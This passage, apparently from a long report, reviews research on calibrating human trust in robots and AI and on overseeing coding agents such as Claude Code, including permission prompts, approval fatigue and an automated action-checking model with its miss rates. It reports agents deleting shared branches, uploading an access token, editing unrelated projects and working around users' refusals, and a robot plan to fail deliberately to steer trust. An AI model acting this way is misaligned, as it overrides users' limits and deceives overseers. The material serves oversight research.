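If owners are slow to notice the broken link, a tally that reacts slowly predicts their trust well but is a poor guide to the robot's reliability. To detect overtrust, a robot needs a quickly updated estimate of its own reliability and a realistic estimate of its user's trust. Guo and Yang assume that reliability stays constant, so their results do not show how quickly people notice a drop.

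### How well the tally fits real people

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered simulated drones while searching the drones' photographs for threats, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang fitted the model's starting totals and weights to each person using that person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the other participants' data. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The older models ran without data on when people intervened, which at least one of them normally uses.

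The model also depends on people continuing to report their trust. Its typical error was 0.059 when they reported it every second trial and 0.085 when they reported it every 25th. Someone busy with a real task may not want to answer that often.

People also differ in how their trust changes. For *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) ran a similar experiment with 130 people and a worse detector, which was right only 62 to 70 percent of the time. For 91 people, trust changed roughly as the tally predicts. Another 25, the "disbelievers", trusted the detector very little throughout, and the other 14, the "oscillators", had wide swings in trust. Guo and Yang had found the same three patterns.

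The assumption that failures count for more than successes did not hold for the largest group in Chung and Yang's experiment. Its average weights were 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure, while the disbelievers' were 0.43 and 6.48. The largest group's starting totals averaged 232 for successes and 128 for failures. These are so large that 100 trials with a detector that is right 66 percent of the time would move predicted trust only from 0.64 to 0.66. These averages may not describe any one person, but many participants seem to have settled on a level of trust early and kept it.

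The disbelievers checked the photographs themselves in 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for the largest group. They did not detect threats significantly better, and they scored lower on the steering task, with 562 out of 1,000 compared with 695.

Knowing a new user's trust pattern in advance would help a machine. Chung and Yang tried to predict the pattern from seven personal characteristics, such as neuroticism and expectations of technology. They were right 70 percent of the time, the same as if they had always guessed the most common pattern. A machine will probably have to observe a user for some time before it can identify their pattern.

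### Detecting overtrust from a user's choices

A machine may not need a numerical estimate of its user's trust if it can detect when the user is making the wrong choice. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked people to inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or examined a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in a thunderstorm. The researchers had told participants that people were right about 75 percent of the time, so it made sense to rely on the drone only in good weather. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

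The program counted it as overtrust if a participant chose automatic inspection for the checkpoint in the storm after choosing it for at least one of the previous two. It then gave one of four cues: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no cues. The researchers analysed results from 116 of the 194 participants. The others had steered the drone too far off its route to inspect enough checkpoints.

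| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Participants who received no cue did not change their behaviour significantly when the storm came, even though the screen showed the drone's reliability falling. Manual inspection increased after all four cues, but only the written message led to significantly more of it than no cue. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people who inspected by hand in the storm were right almost 90 percent of the time, so the extra manual inspections in the message group should have raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, close to the observed 12. The message group also scored significantly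 higher than the group without cues on a measure of how well people told damaged roads from sound ones.

The experiment does not show that the message changed anyone's trust, because the researchers recorded only what participants chose. Participants may have taken the message as an instruction. Following it would still be useful in a storm, but people who follow a message without understanding the reason for it would presumably follow a mistaken one too.

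Okamura and Yamada changed the weather twice in a follow-up with 70 people, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020). They also showed the message to people who inspected by hand when the drone would have done better. When the weather went from good to bad and back, people who could get the message inspected by hand 19, 50 and 22 percent of the time in the three spells, compared with 23, 28 and 26 percent for people who couldn't. But when the weather was bad at the start and end, people without the message also adapted, inspecting by hand 32 percent of the time in the good spell and 63 percent in the second bad spell. So people can learn from experience or a reliability display, though less dependably than with the message.

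Like a guide robot's warnings, these cues depend on the machine detecting that it has become unreliable. But if a drone's software can detect that its inspections are no better than chance, it could make manual inspection the default instead of warning people afterwards. The best reason to let users choose is that some may prefer a quick, poor inspection to none.

### Planning around the user's trust

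In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used estimates of trust to decide what a robot should do next. Their robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and take the object. The human-robot team scored 1 point if the robot cleared a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost no points if the robot dropped a bottle, but lost 4 if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass. If the person stepped in, the team scored 0 for that object.

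These scores determine how confident a person must be in the robot before letting it take each object. If q is the chance that the robot succeeds, letting it take the glass is worth 3q − 9(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.75. For the can, q must be above two-thirds, and for a bottle any chance of success is enough. Someone who thinks the robot has a 70 percent chance of succeeding should therefore let it take the can but not the glass.

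The robot's program cannot observe trust, so it assigns a probability to each level on a seven-point scale and updates these probabilities after each object. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected score, taking into account how each action will affect the person's trust and later decisions. Engineers call this model a partially observable Markov decision process. The researchers built it using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. The planner in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) takes a similar approach and also uses people's takeovers as evidence of trust.

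In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the robot never failed. The trust-aware version took the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison version started with the glass because it was worth the most. Among 201 online participants, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 31 percent less often for the glass and 54 percent less often for the can. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot arm, the reductions were 71 and 100 percent. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

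These results show that it helps to start with easy objects, but not that the robot needs to estimate trust. A robot that always took the bottles first might have done just as well, but the researchers did not test one. Average trust also developed similarly with both versions. In the earlier data, a model of people's behaviour that included trust fitted only slightly better than one without it.

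The researchers also calculated what the robot should do if it would break the glass nine times out of ten and could fail on purpose. The best plan was to reach for the can first. If the person stepped in, their trust was probably already low, and the robot could go on to the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot would deliberately fail with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximize trust.

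Nobody has tried this plan on people in these experiments, and a simple warning might work much better. The robot arm could not speak, but it could have a label reading "This robot often drops glasses." In this version, a bottle was worth 0.3 points. If the person believed the label, took the glass themselves and let the robot clear everything else successfully, the team would score 2.9.

### What displays, explanations and stated limits achieve

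Most aids don't estimate trust. They give every user the same information, such as how confident the system is, how it reached its answer or what it cannot do. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a shift from showing such information all the time to showing it when a user needs it, partly because constant monitoring adds to people's workload.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and finds mixed effects. In one study, telling people what an autonomous vehicle could and could not do reduced accidents with the less capable vehicle. In another, giving users more information about how a system worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

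Most of the papers tested only whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, which does not show whether their trust was at the right level. If people rate their trust in a reliable system at 6 out of 7 and in an unreliable one at 5, they have told the two apart but may still overtrust the unreliable one. Only 18 papers compared how much people relied on a system with how much they should have. None of the studies took place in the field. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did not measure the system's performance. It asked users whether they thought their trust matched that performance, and someone who overtrusts a system will probably say yes.

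Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested the effects of examples and stated limitations with 418 people in the UK. Participants judged 15 assessments of skin lesions by an AI system. Each came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and an image highlighting the areas that had influenced the assessment. Beforehand, some participants saw examples of confident or unconfident assessments, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the result considerably.

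Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no significant difference. The warning about rotation and blurring affected only ratings of individual assessments, and not consistently. It did not affect participants' overall trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences between the groups.

Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because they never found out which assessments were correct. Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases participants saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between their ratings of individual assessments and the system's actual performance. They take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality, but some of the effect may be arithmetic. Someone who rates every assessment 70 out of 100 will look well calibrated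 on a set where the system is right 70 percent of the time and badly calibrated on one where it is right half the time. The set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a system that compares a user's estimated trust in a chatbot with the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness and responds when they differ. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden observer sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse and lowered its trustworthiness score. Participants could see both estimates and the difference between them, but estimated trust did not change after 16 of the 25 deteriorations.

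This may partly be because the estimate is crude. It depends mostly on whether the user accepts an answer, and someone might accept a flawed answer and correct it later. But the warnings also had little effect. When the system detected overtrust, it told users, "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When it gave only this warning, estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

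When users trusted the chatbot too much, adding an explanation raised their estimated trust in three of four cases and narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in only one. Correcting the answer narrowed the gap all six times, because it raised the chatbot's trustworthiness score. These counts are very small, and the observer chose when to step in, but they suggest that it may be easier to improve a bad answer than to persuade someone to trust it less.

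### Can a machine tell how much someone trusts it?

Reliance is only weak evidence of trust. In the drone task, manual inspection took longer and participants had a time limit, so some may have chosen automatic inspection to save time. A robot also can't learn much from a single choice. Suppose 90 percent of people with high trust and 50 percent of people with low trust would let the table-clearing robot take the can, and the two groups are equally common. Someone who lets it take the can then has a 64 percent chance of having high trust. If the robot responded to that choice by dropping bottles on purpose, it would misjudge more than a third of the people who made it.

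Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting their rule to account for how willing people are to do the task by hand. A better reply is that a warning system often doesn't need to estimate how much someone trusts it. A driver who has fallen asleep needs waking whether they overtrusted the car or were exhausted. This reply works for warnings about dangerous reliance, but not for a robot that chooses its actions to change someone's trust.

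The machine's estimate of its own reliability can be wrong too. Ding and colleagues initially set the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.66, so the system registered undertrust at the start of every session, before the chatbot had answered any questions. When the system registered undertrust, it told people that they could rely on it. If a machine overestimates its own reliability, its attempts to correct people's trust will encourage overtrust.

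### Managing trust or manipulating it

A machine that can predict what will raise or lower its user's trust can use that knowledge against the user. Guo and Yang suggest that when an owner's trust falls unexpectedly, a home robot could try to regain it, for example with the apologies and promises discussed earlier. But the owner may have good reason to trust the robot less. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that a good reputation or a human-like appearance can also raise trust without making a system more reliable. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports the highest trust in its scenario with an unreliable robot, although only a third of that robot's tasks succeeded. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions and doesn't show how users would behave, since no people took part.

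Defenders can reply that a machine cannot avoid influencing trust. The table-clearing robot has to start with some object, and starting with the glass also affects how much people trust it. A person who lends a new colleague the cheap tools before the expensive ones is not manipulating anyone. On this view, designers should take the effect into account and aim to bring people's trust closer to what the machine can do.

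This is a good defence of influencing trust, but it doesn't justify every method. A useful test is whether the method would still work if the user knew about it. Starting with bottles would, because a user who knows the reason still gets real evidence that the robot can lift them. But a user who knows that the robot dropped a bottle on purpose learns nothing about its grip, so Chen and colleagues' plan would depend on deception, even though it is meant to protect the glass.

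The robot's objective also matters. Chen and colleagues told participants how the team scored points, and they programmed the robot to maximise the same score. If a company instead rewarded its robot for being used more often, the same planning method could lead users to trust the robot more than its performance justified. Independently comparing users' trust with the robot's performance would help to expose this, but the company would have to disclose how often the robot failed.

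### When calibration may be the wrong goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it does not fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI system correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the recommendation was well calibrated, but waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience might have been better.

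Benk and Sokol base their argument on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want, whereas in a large-world problem some of these are unknown or still changing. Calibration needs a correct answer to compare trust with, and a large-world problem may not have one. The AI system may also change what its user wants, and so change the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to also help people work out how to make a decision and what the goals and alternatives are, before anyone asks whether to accept a recommendation.

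Benk and Sokol argue that defining calibration more rigorously with statistical decision theory would again assume a small world, with known goals and an ideal choice to compare people's choices with. A more modest defence of calibration is that most large-world problems contain small-world questions. The hiker still needs to know whether the left path is shorter, and a lawyer who is unsure what the client wants still needs to know whether a cited case exists. Calibrated trust is useful for those questions even if it cannot settle the whole decision. Benk and Sokol would probably accept this, since they object to calibration as a general-purpose goal and do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

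Their criticism matters little for potholes and wine glasses, where it is clear what counts as a failure, but it matters more for chatbots. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but rejected inaccurate answers to questions with a clear standard of correctness. A single trust score cannot represent that difference. When a question is open-ended, a chatbot would help the user more by listing what it left out and what it assumed about their goals than by showing how confident it is.

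## Claude Code: approving a coding agent's actions one by one

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent that changes files and runs commands on its user's computer. The user types a request, such as "fix the login page", and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests, looks at the results and tries again until it finishes or needs help. A mistake can do damage before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer.

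Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each request led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do, but 20 percent of those on how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

A coding agent sometimes goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the shared copy of a project. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent was trying to help but took initiative the user had not intended.

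### What a permission prompt asks

Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask for the user's approval before acting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It can read the project's files without asking.

To judge an approval prompt, the user needs to know what the command will do and whether it falls within the request, but the prompt may show neither. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent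 Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products people use show a raw command on a single line.

A fuller description of the command would not always help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Copying a customer list into a folder is harmless unless an earlier step made that folder public. A user could study the prompt for a minute and still miss the danger, so the check's d for that fault is close to zero.

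### What an approval rate shows

Users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to the March report and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Anthropic sees this as evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Approval fatigue is closely related to complacency, but it sets in even though the device keeps interrupting the user.

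To judge how well users review prompts, we need to know how many of the dangerous ones they refuse, and the approval rate alone doesn't measure that. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 99.9 percent. Users who approve 97 percent refuse 300, thirty times as many as necessary. Those 300 could include all ten dangerous prompts or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same.

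The catch rate also determines whether prompts are worth reading. If a dangerous command takes five hours to put right, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, approving every prompt unread loses an average of 18 seconds per prompt. Someone who reads each prompt for ten seconds and catches every danger saves a net eight seconds per prompt. Someone who glances at each one for three seconds and catches 13.6 percent of the dangers saves only about 2.4 seconds, which is less than the time spent glancing. The calculation changes if the damage is much worse, such as a leak of customers' data.

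People do refuse other kinds of request. Claude Code can present a plan before it changes anything, and users rejected 39 percent of these plans. A plan is easier to read than a command, and it covers what to do, which users mostly decide themselves. But someone who rejects a plan may just want a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well people spot danger either. Some dangers also don't appear in a plan. "Delete the old branches" may look fine, but the harm depends on which branches the command matches.

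### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic measured the catch rate in an experiment that it reported in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

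Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, caught the command. An automated check that Anthropic built to take over most approvals blocked it in 937 cases, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well however long the session lasted.

Combining the check with the testers would have helped very little, stopping 943 commands instead of 937, because the testers caught only six of the 116 that the check missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, we would expect them to have caught about 16. The commands that got past the check may also have been harder for people to recognise.

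Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make the automated check its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. A developer who might lose a month of work would probably review each command more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop from 17 to 5 percent, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The 13.6 percent also doesn't separate testers who didn't read the prompt from those who read it but didn't understand it. Fewer prompts would help the first group, but the second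 would need clearer ones.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He also notes that the automated check would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

Human reviewers did better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of those seven.

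Yan's task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were worth questioning. The assistant's overreach was also milder. One example was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of Yan's participants allowed and many of them may have wanted. The two experiments are therefore compatible. People can review an agent's actions reasonably well when requests are few and readable, but are much worse at finding one dangerous command in a long series of routine ones.

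More prompts can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this from a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose a session has 200 actions and a dangerous one comes near the end. A reviewer who checks every action would catch it about 5 percent of the time. Now suppose a filter passes on only ten actions and includes the dangerous one 90 percent of the time. A fresher reviewer who catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions they see would stop this one about 15 percent of the time, which is three times better but still poor.

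### Better supervision or less care

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

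Anthropic infers that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Data from the company's own staff offer some evidence that the extra freedom was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The figures could also mean that people take less care. Many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

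Longer turns could also account for the increase. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each request led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If turns lengthen in the same way as people gain experience with Claude Code, new users interrupt about once every 100 actions and experienced users about once every 133, which would mean slightly less supervision per action. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the tool, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a higher rate of interruption per turn doesn't prove closer supervision.

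*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners who use various agents. About 48 percent of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, while 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so inattention may well be more common than they reported. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the point of working faster.

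Many of the same people check the work in other ways. In the survey, 74 percent reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 69 percent interrupted or redirected it when necessary. They also paid more attention to important or risky tasks, so their trust differed by task. These findings fit Anthropic's interpretation better than the idea that experienced users have stopped supervising.

Watching the agent and reviewing its work afterwards are good ways to catch bad code, because a developer can test the code and restore an earlier version. They help much less with actions that take effect immediately and can't be undone, such as sending a password to an outside service. Neither study measured how many such actions experienced users stopped, so it is unclear whether experienced users are safer than beginners.

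### Permissions that users write once

Standing permissions let users avoid approving the same action repeatedly. For example, a developer might allow the agent to run a particular test command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that allowed commands in advance.

Many of these rules allowed almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users let the agent run any command, and another 43 percent let it run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules. Nearly half of all active users had a very broad rule if the first is true, and about a quarter did if the second is. Anthropic also reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission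 prompts.

Someone who writes a broad rule to save a few clicks on familiar commands may not realize that it also permits commands they have never seen. Some users probably know this and accept the risk. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure. A program that learned from people's past clicks, as Wijesekera and colleagues' did with phone permissions, could turn a tired user's approvals into a lasting policy.

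Narrower rules can't express everything users want. Many developers write conditions in ordinary language in an instruction file that Claude Code reads. The agent may fail to follow these instructions, whereas a built-in rule blocks the action. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that built-in controls could enforce at most about a sixth of the security rules in these files. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which permission rules don't examine.

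Even when the controls work, an agent can go beyond its task while staying within its permissions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who refuses a request may be rejecting only that command or any way of achieving the same result, and a prompt with two buttons doesn't let them specify which.

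Yan tested whether ordinary users could write better rules if the choices were simpler. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. This group blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (about 40 percent), doing worse than people who were asked to approve each action. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

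The main reason was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed everything. Yan's data can't explain this difference, but people who have written rules may feel they have already done the careful part. Part of the gap may come from selection, since anyone who chose "never" did not see the prompts they would have refused. But selection can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less.

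The groups did not differ reliably in how much control they felt they had, even though the rule-writers let more overreach through. This supports the earlier concern about smart homes that giving people control may raise their trust without making it more accurate.

### The check that became the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated approval, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. By December, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code started in auto mode for anyone with a recent version.

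In auto mode, a second AI model reviews proposed actions in the user's place. It checks them against the user's requests but doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive and wrong. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass examines what was flagged. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without this review. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

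The share of dangerous actions that the check misses varies widely between tests:

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | 7% |

The 17 percent figure comes from the most realistic test, but it is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

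Unclear requests are therefore the hardest cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the check on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. They stress that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because their requests were unlike ordinary use. But people do give vague instructions, and those who do should expect less protection than the headline figures suggest.

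In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check catches 83 percent of those, it will block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones in every 100,000, so only about one block in six would be justified. Drivers would learn to ignore a collision warning with that record. False alarms do less harm here because most blocks go back to the agent, which tries something else, and the user can concentrate on the few cases that reach them.

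Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The two modes may also differ in which sessions get flagged.

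An attacker can also hide instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without auto mode's check, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Willison would like more independent confirmation of these results, and prefers to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

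Users can still forbid particular actions in every mode or require Claude Code to always ask before taking them. They can also add to the check's rules and exceptions, and list the services that belong to their organisation. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the check by default trusts only the folder the user is working in and the online copies already linked to that project. It also ignores very broad standing permissions while auto mode is on. Users can return to manual approval at any time, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

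### Has trust been reduced or moved?

A user who switches from manual approval to auto mode trusts the agent less in one sense, because a separate reviewer now checks its riskier actions, but the user has to trust that reviewer too. A user who used to read every prompt carefully gives up control by switching, while one who used to approve everything probably gets a better check than their own.

Users can partly inspect the second system. Anthropic publishes the kinds of action it blocks, and users can list the default rules and change them. But they can't predict from the rules the model's decision in a particular case, especially when it depends on whether their own words amounted to consent. A wrongly blocked action may show up as a delay or a question, but a harmful action it misses looks just like a safe one until the damage appears. As with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, months without trouble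 are weak evidence about rare failures.

The check is also only partly independent of the agent. Anthropic designed it to ignore the agent's arguments, so they can't mislead it. But the March version ran on a Claude model, as Claude Code does, and two models from one company may share blind spots. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's autopilot compared two positions that contained the same error. Auto mode is better than that, since it blocked most of the dangerous commands in every test Anthropic reported, but agreement between the two models is weaker evidence of safety than agreement between two unrelated reviewers.

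Sandboxes reduce the need to trust either model. A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and services. If the agent can't reach the customer database, it doesn't matter whether the check would have stopped it from deleting the records. But someone has to configure each new form of access, and a badly configured sandbox offers less protection than its user believes. Combining a sandbox with auto mode seems sensible for long tasks that nobody will watch.

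### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act does not list ordinary coding agents as high-risk, but keeping their reviewers attentive is a similar problem.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

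These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The evidence from coding agents suggests that awareness of automation bias will not be enough. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents knew they had become less careful, but knowing this had evidently not made them careful again. A provider that only warned its customers about the bias might satisfy a narrow reading of that one clause, but it would have done little to meet the article's main requirement, which is effective oversight.

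A better test would be to slip known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, keep those errors from causing harm, and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment did this with commands. An employer could do it with applications that a screening system had wrongly rejected. The tests should cover the end of a long shift as well as the beginning, because the testers' catch rate fell steeply as the number of prompts grew.

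Anthropic argues in its February study that the law should not require people to approve every action, because such a requirement creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, and in Yan's experiment the people who had to approve every action blocked the most overreach. But they made only 18 decisions. If the law required people to approve hundreds of actions a day, they would probably be working under the same conditions as the testers who caught one danger in 20.

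Article 14 mostly leaves the method open. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. Two people who each catch 13.6 percent of errors would together catch about 25 percent if their lapses were unrelated, and fewer if they tended to miss the same errors.

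Automated checks could make this work more manageable by selecting the cases that people should examine, but they could not replace the people, because Article 14 requires human oversight. People can also approve actions that a check has correctly flagged. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the assistant's actions first and referred all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so regulators and standards bodies will have to decide how many are enough for oversight to count as effective.

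## Personal AI agents: different trust for different tasks

A personal AI agent acts through its user's accounts, and may do tasks as different as looking up a bill, buying a present and emailing the user's boss. Trusting it with one of these tasks is a poor reason to trust it with the others.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in late 2025, runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute commands, change files, browse the web and send messages. Meta's Muse, released on 8 September 2026, runs on a machine in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as similar to a text thread. OpenAI released Dots three weeks later. Dots also have their own cloud computers, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and look for useful work before anyone asks. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that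 a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

### What users can permit, limit and revoke

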